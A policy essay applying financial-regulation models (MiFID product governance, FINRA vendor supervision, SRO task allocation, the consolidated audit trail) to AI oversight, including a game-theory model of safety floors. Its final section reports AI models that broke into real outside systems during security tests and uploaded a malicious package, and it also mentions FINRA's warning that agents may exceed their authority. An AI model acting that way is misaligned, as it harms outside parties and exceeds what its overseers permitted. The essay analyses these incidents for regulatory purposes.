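The AI Act already requires some of these steps. A provider must state a system's intended purpose and collect data on its performance, and a deployer must follow the instructions and report serious problems. Product governance would make this exchange of information more specific.

| Step | Investment product | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Define | The maker describes the customers the product suits and those it does not | The software company lists the jobs, countries and kinds of application the agent can handle, and those it can't |
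| Test | The maker considers how the product would perform in bad conditions | The software company tests the agent on applicants like those it will meet, including people with career gaps |
| Inform | The maker tells sellers about the target market and the risks | The software company puts the limits and test results in the instructions |
| Report back | The seller sends sales data and reports sales to the wrong customers | The employer sends results by group of applicant and reports uses outside the limits |
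| Review | The maker changes the product or how it is sold | The software company corrects the agent or narrows its permitted uses |

A target market for AI has to cover the people a product affects as well as those who buy it. The buyer of a pension is also the person who suffers if it is unsuitable, whereas an employer could be satisfied with a hiring agent that treats applicants badly. The software company would therefore have to define and test the agent for applicants as well as for employers.

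Reports from employers would probably be as patchy as reports from distributors, because an employer that sends its supplier evidence of biased rejections also creates evidence for a lawsuit against itself. The software company could rely partly on figures that nobody has to volunteer, as the PIA did with lapse rates. If its contracts allow, it could record how often recruiters overrule the agent and how far the agent's rankings differ between groups. These figures can also miss problems, since a recruiter who never looks at the rejected applications will never overrule the agent's rejections.

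The way a developer is paid could also cause problems here. A software company that earns a fee for every application its agent screens has a reason to define the target market broadly.

### When the product has no particular purpose

A general-purpose model is much harder to fit into this system. One model may write children's stories, check computer code and rank job applicants, so its developer cannot describe a narrow target market without ruling out most of what customers pay for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this range of uses also makes the model hard to test. If a developer builds a system for one task, evaluators know what to measure and what kinds of input to expect, and they can repeat each other's tests. None of this holds for a general-purpose model, because its benchmark questions often look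 little like real work and its results change with the instructions and further training that other companies add.

Rules for the model itself tend to depend on what all its uses have in common, such as the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and their consequences instead, and keep technical thresholds for severe risks that rules about uses can't practically address. One of the four is employed by Microsoft Research, and the argument suits companies that sell models. But they also say developers should keep some responsibility for harm further down the supply chain, because there are few of them and they control the parts everyone else depends on.

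Finance has general-purpose products too. Almost anyone might reasonably own shares in a large company, and ESMA accepts a broad target market for simple, common investments. This works because the main risk, losing the money, is much the same for every owner. The risk from an AI model depends on how it is used, so labeling a model suitable for the general public would barely help a deployer decide whether it should rank job applicants.

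The company that builds the final product is therefore usually the better choice of "maker". The software company chose the hiring agent's purpose, can test it on real applications, and knows which employers have bought it. The model's developer is closer to a supplier of parts and should report changes and known faults. MiFID II already allows for several makers, but firms that design a product together must set out their responsibilities in a written agreement, much as the AI Act requires of a provider and its suppliers.

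This has limits. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may change so much when another company adapts it that nobody can cleanly separate the supplier's part from the rest. The software company may be unable to fix a fault in the model, and it cannot know whether other companies' hiring agents have the same fault. A product's target market is also irrelevant to somebody who wants a model's help to build a weapon. That risk comes from what the model can do, so the developer has to test for it regardless of what products other companies build.

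When a developer offers its own chatbot to the public, it is both maker and seller, and people use the chatbot for purposes the developer never planned. Wang and colleagues say that many uses of a model are hard to foresee. That is true before release, but afterwards a developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers can find out what people use it for. If the developer finds that thousands of small employers are using the chatbot to rank job applicants, it could treat hiring as part of the chatbot's target market and either test the chatbot for that use or block that use.

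## Placing the duty on the downstream firm alone

Product governance divides the work between the maker and the seller of an investment. A simpler rule would make the firm that uses a product responsible for all of it and place no duty on the suppliers. FINRA treats software this way. A broker may buy almost any program or service from another company but remains responsible for complying with the rules, and FINRA has no authority over the supplier. New York City similarly put the whole duty on employers when it regulated AI in hiring.

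### Software that a broker buys

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to supervise its staff through a system, including written procedures, that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-29* (2021) applies this duty to work done by vendors, the outside companies that supply brokers with software and services. A broker must supervise a task done by a vendor or a vendor's subcontractor if it would have to supervise its own staff doing the same task. The broker keeps "ultimate responsibility" for compliance when it outsources the task.

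FINRA proposed a rule on outsourcing but never adopted it, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2021). It disciplines brokers under its general rules instead. Notice 21-29 describes one vendor that exposed customers' names, account numbers and social security numbers on the public internet, and another that misconfigured a cloud server, which let foreign hackers in. Other vendors lost emails that brokers had to keep by law, in some cases because the vendor's system made deleted emails unrecoverable after 30 days. FINRA punished the brokers each time. It charged them with supervising badly or failing to keep their records, so a broker that had chosen its vendor carefully and kept checking its work would have had some defense.

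The notice also lists questions for brokers to consider, such as whether the firm has anyone who can judge the vendor's work, whether the vendor checks its own subcontractors, and what happens to customers if the vendor fails. None of these is a requirement. FINRA can sometimes regulate a vendor's employees directly, because anyone whose work requires registration must generally register, even if they work for a vendor. That would rarely apply to staff at a developer of general-purpose models.

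FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Notice 24-09, 2024) applies the same approach to generative AI. It creates no new obligations, and the rules are the same whether a broker builds an AI tool, buys one, or finds that a product it already owns now has AI features. The broker should evaluate the tool before using it. If the tool helps supervise staff, for instance by reviewing their emails, FINRA says the broker's procedures should cover the model's reliability and accuracy.

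Later guidance is more detailed. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report, suggests that brokers store prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors and bias. It also warns that AI agents may exceed the authority users meant to give them, and that their work can be hard to trace when it involves many steps. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published in January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, described the kinds of agents that brokers were exploring. Some write software or look for market manipulation, and others devise trading strategies and carry out the trades.

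By December 2026 FINRA was advising more caution. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggested keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts, which would rule out the trading agents Ruppert had described 11 months earlier. A quarter of FINRA's members had told it they used generative AI, twice the share of the year before.

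### What this achieves

A customer who loses money to a faulty tool does not have to work out which company caused the fault. The broker is the firm the customer chose, and FINRA can examine and fine it.

Because the rules do not depend on the technology a firm uses, FINRA could also apply them to generative AI at once, without a long wait like the one for the EU's rules on high-risk AI.

The arrangement also puts some pressure on vendors. A broker that may be fined over lost emails has good reason to demand better storage, and a company whose business is archiving brokers' emails has good reason to provide it. The pressure is weaker on the developer of a general-purpose model, which has customers in every industry. Most of FINRA's members are small, and losing any one of them would do little harm to a large developer.

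### What a broker cannot find out about a model

Suppose a small broker pays for access to a model that reads its salespeople's emails and flags signs of misconduct. The broker can test the model on old emails it knows were suspicious. It can also keep logs and have someone read a sample of the emails the model did not flag. These checks would give it a fair idea of how often the model misses familiar kinds of misconduct, though a small firm may have few real examples to test with.

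The broker can find out what data the developer used to train the model, what faults the developer's own tests found, and whether the model has failed at other brokers only by asking, and the developer may not answer. An update can make the broker's tests out of date, and the broker can follow FINRA's advice to track the version only if the developer says when it changes the model. If the AI is a feature inside another product, the broker may not even know it is there. FINRA's 2026 oversight report therefore encourages brokers to assess how their vendors use generative AI, according to *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks*, a summary by Global Relay, which sells compliance software.

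Knight Capital missed a fault in a router even though it could inspect all of the code. A broker that can only send questions to another firm's model and read the answers has a harder time finding faults.

Thousands of brokers also duplicate work when they separately put the same questions to the same few developers. FINRA could reduce this by collecting what its members learn. It already runs a center for sharing intelligence on fraud and cyberattacks. Almazora reports that the center launched in March 2026 and that more than 1,300 firms had joined by November. If brokers also shared the faults they found in AI models, a small firm could benefit from a large firm's tests. FINRA could then warn every member about a fault, but it still could not order the developer to fix it.

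### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Since July 2023, these employers have had to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days in advance. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a reference page from a company that sells these audits, lists the penalty for a first violation as $500. The law does not require the vendor that built the tool to arrange an audit.

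The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. The usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is often a warning sign in US discrimination cases. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but does not set a minimum.

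*Null Compliance* (2024) gives early evidence of how the law worked. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, and found audits from 18 of them and notices about the tools from 13. The other 373 employers, for which they found no audit, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool. The law also covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

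Nearly all of the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have decided the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance. The Comptroller's statement, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled to identify violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, which are the main ways to break the law. The department also depended heavily on complaints,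 but applicants who do not know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, consultants Timko and Schmidt advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The same duties were still in force in June 2026, according to Langley's page.

FINRA and New York City both put the duty on the user of a tool, but FINRA is far better placed to enforce it. FINRA has a list of all its members, examines them, and can demand their records. The city has no list of the employers that use hiring tools. It could get one more easily from vendors, which know their customers and are far fewer than the city's employers. If vendors had to report which employers use their tools, the city would know which employers to check, even if the law left the audit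 to employers.

### When applicants sue the vendor

Other laws may still make a vendor liable. Workday sells human-resources software, including tools that screen job applicants for other companies. In 2023 Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully to many employers that used Workday, sued Workday. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports that much of Workday's defense is that it only supplies software and does not hire anyone. In 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by doing part of their screening.

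In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. The claim is for disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin thought the same evidence could show whether Workday's system had this effect on everyone, however much weight individual employers gave its recommendations. As in the EU hiring example, the vendor is better placed than any one employer to find such a pattern.

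In 2026 Lin also rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reports. The plaintiffs also alleged that Workday's tools discriminated against people with disabilities by taking account of employment gaps and medical leave, which are common among people who have had illnesses such as cancer. This allegation closely resembles the earlier EU example of a hiring agent that marks down career gaps. On June 22 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and operates the tools from California, and Lin thought this was a close enough connection to the state.

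Workday then asked for permission to appeal the age ruling immediately. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on July 6, 2026, that Lin refused because an appeal at that stage would not advance the case. More than three years after Mobley sued, none of these rulings has decided whether the tools discriminate.

The case also shows how a lawsuit can make information about a tool harder to get. On May 29 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The threat of a lawsuit gives a vendor good reason to test its tools for bias, but this ruling gives it a reason to have lawyers run the tests and keep the results private. The vendor might lose that protection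 if it shared the results with employers. Employers held responsible for a tool may therefore never see the best evidence about it, unless a law requires the vendor to share it.

Workday is in the position of the software company in the hiring example. Even if Workday loses, the case will not decide whether the developer of a general-purpose model is liable when another company builds a biased tool with it.

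### How a rule for the downstream firm can make a product less safe

A duty on the downstream firm can do harm even if that firm always complies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of two companies. One develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, as the software company does in the hiring example.

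The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or "floor", for one or both companies. The companies agree on how to share their revenue. The developer then builds a model with safety level β₀, and the downstream firm raises the safety of the final product to β₁. Safer products earn more. Total revenue is rβ₁, and the developer's share is δ, a number between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

- developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
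- downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Costs rise with the square of the improvement because each further improvement is harder than the last. Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

Suppose r = 2, δ = ½ and c₀ = c₁ = 1, and δ stays fixed whatever the regulator does. Each company then receives revenue equal to the final safety level, β₁. If the downstream firm raises safety by x, it earns x more and pays x², so its best choice is x = 0.5. The developer can predict this, so it expects a final safety level of β₀ + 0.5 and a payoff of β₀ + 0.5 − β₀², which is highest when β₀ = 0.5. The final level is therefore 1, and each company's payoff is 0.75.

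Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of at least 0.9, which is below the product's current level of 1. The developer now knows that the downstream firm has to reach 0.9 even if it starts from nothing. If the developer does no safety work, the downstream firm will do all of it at a cost of 0.81, because the remaining profit of 0.09 is still better than walking away. The developer then receives 0.9 and pays nothing, which is more than the 0.75 it made before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

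A second floor of 0.5, on the developer, rules out that strategy and brings the final level back to 1. The table also shows the results for higher floors.

| Floor on downstream firm | Floor on developer | Developer's safety level (β₀) | Final safety level (β₁) | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | None | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
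| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | None | About 0.1 | 1.2 | About 1.19 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, a floor on the downstream firm alone reduces safety only if it is between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the developer makes more by continuing to invest. Above 1, the floor improves the product, but the downstream firm pays for nearly all of the improvement. When the floor is 1.2, the developer invests just enough to keep the downstream firm from withdrawing.

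In the last row, the product is safer than it was without regulation and both companies make more money. Each company's safety work increases the other's revenue, but neither takes that into account when it decides how much to do. Both could gain by promising to do more, but once the developer had done its part, the downstream firm would be better off breaking its promise. Floors on both companies make the promises binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

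These results do not depend on the numbers in the illustration. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs are squared in this way and both companies get some of the revenue, some floor on the downstream firm alone makes the product less safe. They also prove that some pair of floors makes both companies better off. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows.

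In practice, a downstream firm facing a new rule might demand a larger share of the revenue, which the illustration does not allow for. Laufer and colleagues work through a case where the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff, and a weak floor still backfires. In simulations, they found the same result with other standard bargaining theories and in games where companies invested in a product's performance as well as its safety.

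### How well the model fits AI

In the model, safety is a single number that everyone can measure, and penalties are strict enough that every company obeys. Local Law 144 had neither a minimum level of safety nor reliable enforcement, so its poor results are not evidence that downstream rules backfire. A developer that expects the downstream firm to ignore the minimum has no reason to reduce its own safety work.

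The model also assumes that customers will pay more for a safer product. This is reasonable for a security assistant that must not leak a hospital's data, but less so for a hiring agent, whose buyers do not suffer from its bias. If employers would pay nothing extra for a fairer agent, the developer would probably do little about bias anyway, and a rule for the software company could hardly make the developer do less. Laufer and colleagues' warning therefore matters most for the kinds of safety that customers already want.

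The theoretical model also assumes that the downstream firm can make up for whatever the developer leaves out, if it spends enough. However, a broker that rents an AI model can pay people to check its output but cannot retrain it. If only the developer can fix a fault, a strict rule might force the broker to stop using the AI model. The developer would then have to fix the fault or lose the customer, so the rule could make the developer do more. Competition could have a similar effect, because a real software company could switch to a rival developer whose AI model needed less work, whereas the theoretical model has only one developer.

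This does not make a downstream duty useless, but it suggests adding a minimum standard for the developer. A duty to disclose information would not have the same effect. In the model, both companies already know everything about the product, so the developer would still leave the work to the downstream firm. Disclosure would help a real software company see how much work the developer had left for it, but the company would still have to do that work. The EU's AI Act comes close to combining a strict downstream duty with disclosure by the developer for high-risk systems built on general-purpose models that do not pose systemic risk.

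## Dividing surveillance and examinations among several regulators

A US broker that trades on several exchanges belongs to several self-regulatory organizations (SROs), each legally required to enforce the securities laws and its own rules on that broker. If they all did this in full, the broker would go through much the same examination many times. SROs have had ways to divide examinations since the 1970s, but they did not combine their trading data until 2024. The industry is still arguing about who should run the combined system and pay for it.

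### Three ways to share the oversight of a broker

Rule 17d-1 covers a broker's finances, such as whether it has enough capital. If a broker belongs to more than one SRO, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the SEC to designate one of them to examine its finances, taking into account what each SRO is able to do. The others no longer have to examine the broker's finances, and the rule allows them to tell its customers so. Without that notice, customers might assume that an exchange had examined the broker's finances when it had not.

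Rule 17d-2 (eCFR, *Program for allocation of regulatory responsibility*) lets SROs divide their other duties. Two or more SROs can file a plan that sets out which of them will receive a shared member's reports and which will handle examinations and enforcement. Once the SEC approves the plan, an SRO that has given up a task is no longer legally responsible for it.

These plans are very specific. When the NASD took over some work from the exchange NYSE Arca, the plan in the Federal Register (2006) listed every exchange rule and federal rule that the NASD would enforce. A much larger plan, which the SEC (2026) approved in amended form in May, covers FINRA and most of the exchanges and divides up enforcement of certain trading rules and the audit trail rules. PolicyRisk's *SEC Rope 40 Exchanges Into One Giant Oversight Tangle* explains that FINRA examines its own members under those trading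 rules, while a broker outside FINRA answers to one designated exchange.

An exchange can also pay FINRA to do regulatory work under a service contract. The exchange remains legally responsible for that work, much as a broker is for tasks it outsources to a vendor.

Suppose a broker belongs to FINRA and to two exchanges, the real exchange 24X and a fictional Exchange B. 24X's plan with FINRA took effect in May 2025, according to the SEC's *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2025). PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves FINRA-24X Pact to Cut Regulatory Overlap* reports that FINRA took over the rules the two have in common, while 24X kept responsibility for trading on its own market. Exchange B has a similar plan but pays FINRA to watch its market. The SEC has designated FINRA to examine the broker's finances.

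| Problem at the broker | Who should find it | Who is legally responsible for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capital | FINRA, under Rule 17d-1 | FINRA |
| Breach of a rule that FINRA and both exchanges share | FINRA, under the Rule 17d-2 plans | FINRA |
| Bait orders on 24X | 24X | 24X |
| Bait orders on Exchange B | FINRA, under a service contract | Exchange B |

Every problem in the table has someone responsible for it. But if a customer places bait orders on 24X and trades on Exchange B, each market's surveillance may find only half of the scheme. FINRA tried to fill such gaps by supplementing its own audit trail with data from exchanges that had hired it. The SEC says building a full picture from these sources was still slow, complex and prone to error.

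### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion in market value. The heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq blamed each other on television, according to The Fiscal Times. The SEC lacked the data to determine who was right and had to ask the exchanges for their records. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said dozens of specialists needed four months to assemble and process the information on a few hours of trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012).

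The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published joint findings that autumn that traced the start of the crash to a large automated sale of stock-index futures. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. So a complete record of share trading would have saved the SEC months of work, but it would have left out the futures trading, which was an important part of what happened.

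### How the audit trail works

The SEC's remedy was the consolidated audit trail, which it ordered the SROs to build in 2012. It covers shares and stock options but not futures.

Each firm that handles an order reports its own part, using its own identifier. The database links these reports in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the whole order a single number. It also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers and accounts. In the example, an investigator could see that the same customer had placed the bait orders on 24X and traded on Exchange B.

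The SROs jointly own the database and hire a contractor to run it. They were due to start reporting to it on November 15, 2017. SEC chairman Jay Clayton refused their request for more time, but they missed the deadline anyway. In August 2018 they still had not begun, and they and their contractor, Thesys Technologies, had recently missed self-imposed deadlines, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, Exchanges Set New CAT Schedule After Missing Deadline* (2018).

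The exchanges' consortium then fired Thesys, as WatersTechnology's *CAT Delayed Further as Thesys Ousted, Finra Tipped as Successor* reports. The SROs chose FINRA to replace it after talks with two other bidders, according to Cherry Bekaert's *FINRA to Operate Consolidated Audit Trail System*. Brokers joined the system in five phases, and the SROs declared it complete in July 2024, 14 years after the flash crash.

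### Who pays for the audit trail

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the database would cost at most $65 million to build and about $55 million a year to run. By the end of 2022 the SROs had spent $518 million on building it, and their initial 2025 budget for running it was over $248 million.

Part of the reason is that trading grew much faster than expected. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of the number the database took in during 2024. Options quotes grew especially fast, from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

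The way the SROs governed the database probably made its costs harder to control. Each SRO has one vote on the committee that runs the database, and brokers have none. FINRA complains that four companies that each own several exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes and can therefore impose costs on everyone else.

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost of each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the SRO involved. But it let SROs pass their third on to their members, so brokers could end up paying the full cost.

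The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the formula in July 2025 in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025). The SEC had always said that SROs and brokers would both pay, and it had not explained why brokers might now pay the whole bill. It had also relied on its 2016 economic analysis after actual costs had exceeded the estimates. The court did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful.

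In March 2026, the SEC approved a new formula that keeps the three-way split but does not let SROs add a fee that passes their share directly to members. The database cannot bill brokers after March 2028. The same two plaintiffs have also challenged this formula, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supports their challenge.

### Privacy and the plan for the SEC to take over

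A database of everybody's trades is an obvious target for hackers. The SEC removed personal details in stages, starting with Social Security numbers in 2020. In January 2026 it ended the collection of customer and account information. The database still contains customer codes, so it keeps most of its value for surveillance, but investigators have to ask brokers for names, which slows investigations.

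Chris Iacovella, president of the American Securities Association, called the Consolidated Audit Trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to government surveillance and foreign hackers (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data had already strengthened the critics' case.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the database. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would pay. Comments are due by January 25, 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). FINRA, Citadel, several exchanges and the main trade association for securities firms had supported funding from Congress, which would relieve them of the bill. In August, Atkins had written in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes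 Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027.

Randall reports that the plan would remove more than $100 million a year in operating costs. That is nearly two-thirds of the 2026 budget of about $156 million, so the savings may have been calculated from an earlier, higher budget. Moving the bill to taxpayers does not itself save money. The stronger argument for the plan is that one organization would both decide what to collect and have to justify the cost. However, Congress could later refuse to fund it.

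### Three frauds that examiners missed

Better data alone would not have stopped some of the worst frauds of the period. Bernard Madoff ran both a genuine brokerage and a Ponzi scheme disguised as an advisory business in the same firm. FINRA examined the brokerage but had no authority over investment advice. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board accepted that this limited what FINRA could do, but also found that FINRA's examiners had come across facts worth pursuing.

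The SEC had no such excuse, because it could examine the whole firm. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations but never properly checked with an independent source whether he was making the trades he claimed. At one point its Washington and New York offices were examining him separately, and the New York examiners learned about the other examination from Madoff.

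Allen Stanford's fraud raised more doubt about which regulator was responsible. His US broker sold certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua, in a scheme worth about $7 billion. FINRA's committee found that the organization had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. But some staff doubted that the certificates were securities, and therefore that FINRA had authority over them.

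This doubt was reasonable, but it did not justify stopping. A broker that FINRA supervised was selling the certificates to its own customers, and FINRA could have looked at how it sold them. The SEC's inspector general found in 2010 that the agency's examiners in Fort Worth had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997. They examined Stanford's firm four times in eight years, but the enforcement staff did not seriously pursue the case until late 2005. Examiners and enforcers worked for the same agency, so merging regulators would not have solved this problem.

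The National Futures Association, the SRO for the futures industry, was clearly responsible for overseeing Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, and examined it regularly. Yet Peregrine's founder, Russell Wasendorf, forged bank statements for nearly 20 years and stole about $215 million from customers. When examiners wrote to the bank to confirm a balance, they used an address Wasendorf had given them for a post-office box he controlled, and he sent back forged replies.

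The fraud ended in July 2012, after the association started confirming balances with banks electronically. In 2013, a review the association commissioned from Berkeley Research Group concluded that the association's auditors had worked competently by the standards of the time. That may be fair, but it means those standards let auditors rely on a document the suspect could fake.

Of the three cases, only Madoff's involved a clear gap in an examiner's authority, and another regulator had all the authority it needed in that case. In the Madoff and Peregrine cases, the check that mattered was asking someone outside the firm.

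### What happens when oversight moves

These failures are famous, so they are weak evidence of how divided oversight works in ordinary cases. Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar had better evidence in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019). After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress moved midsize investment advisers, mostly those managing between $25 million and $100 million, from SEC oversight to state regulators, while larger advisers stayed with the SEC. The economists compared how client complaints changed in the two groups.

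Relative to the others, complaints against the advisers who moved rose by 30% to 40% of the usual rate. If 10 in every 1,000 advisers normally receive a complaint in a given period, this would mean three or four more. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources, and among advisers who had past complaints or were further from the regulator's office.

Complaints rose most where regulators were weakest. If clients found it easier to complain to a state, complaints could in principle have risen without more misconduct, but that would not easily explain this pattern. The study suggests that even a clear transfer of responsibility can do harm if the new regulator can't do the work.

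In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022), Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson linked FINRA's records to those of other regulators, including state insurance departments, to follow brokers who left FINRA's system by choice or after being forced out. They found that brokers with records of misconduct could carry on giving financial advice or selling products under a less strict regime. Someone removed from one regulator's register can therefore keep working in finance. The people who moved differ from those who stayed, so the study cannot show that weak oversight caused anything they did later.

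### Dividing enforcement of AI law

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee most high-risk systems. If the hiring agent in Ireland turns out to be biased, an Irish authority deals with the software company and the employer, while the AI Office deals with the model's developer. The country's financial supervisor would normally oversee a bank's loan assistant, even if the assistant ran on the same model.

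Under the Act, an Irish authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for it. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both.

This is less exact than a plan under Rule 17d-2. If the Irish authority suspects that the bias comes from the model, while the AI Office thinks it comes from the software company's instructions, each could wait for the other, as FINRA's staff hesitated over Stanford's certificates. The AI Office and the national authorities could publish a list naming one authority for each duty, like the one NYSE Arca and the NASD drew up. In unforeseen cases, the authority that receives the first complaint could keep the case until another accepts it in writing.

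In the United States, a frontier developer may soon have to answer to California, New York and perhaps a federal regulator. A rule like Rule 17d-1 would let one of them examine the developer's safety procedures while the others relied on its work. States would first have to be satisfied that the lead examiner had enough skilled staff. The results on investment advisers suggest that location or a legal claim to jurisdiction is, by itself, a poor basis for choosing a regulator.

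Whoever examines a developer should not rely only on documents it supplies. An examiner could compare a developer's list of incidents with complaints from the companies that use its model, or check its account of a test against a cloud provider's logs. Outside auditors could do some of this work.

### Who puts the incident reports together

A developer may see the same odd behavior in the products of 40 software companies without knowing whether it hurt anyone. An employer may know that one applicant was unfairly rejected but not that the same thing is happening elsewhere. Somebody has to combine the two kinds of information, but reporting laws mostly send them to different places.

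The EU has a partial solution. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about serious incidents reported to them, and developers of models that pose systemic risk report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission could therefore receive reports about a faulty hiring agent from both the software company and the model's developer. But a developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold has no such duty, so the Commission may get only the software company's report.

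California and New York have each set up their own reporting. California's law provides for yearly summaries that omit identifying details. These summaries may help identify trends, but nobody could use them to match a developer's report with a deployer's.

Following the example of the audit trail, each report in a matching system could include an incident number, the exact model version, a code for the customer's account and the time. The companies' clocks would have to agree closely enough for an investigator following an agent through several of their systems to tell which action came first. AI incidents rarely need the precision of the SEC's November proposal, which would require firms to keep most of the clocks they use to record trading within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and to keep the synchronization logs for at least three years.

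AI regulators shouldn't copy the whole audit trail. Its cost grew with the volume of trading because it collects every order, and a database of every request to every AI model would be far more intrusive because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. It would be much cheaper and safer for companies to keep their own logs for a fixed period and report only incidents, with identifiers that let a regulator request the right logs later. But regulators wouldn't see a pattern across companies until at least one company recognized its part as an incident.

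Lawmakers should also decide early who pays for combining the reports and who controls the budget. If developers alone ran the system and could bill deployers for it, they would repeat the arrangement that brokers fought in court.

### The 2026 test incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

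Anthropic identified two separate failures. The test environment was open to the internet when it should have been closed, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the models' behavior to be misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The developer is clearly responsible for how its model behaves, but responsibility for the test environment can be harder to assign. A developer may build the environment itself, hire a specialist to build it, or give an outside evaluator access to the model. Identifying a misconfiguration as the technical cause does not settle which of these parties had the duty to check the connection before the test.

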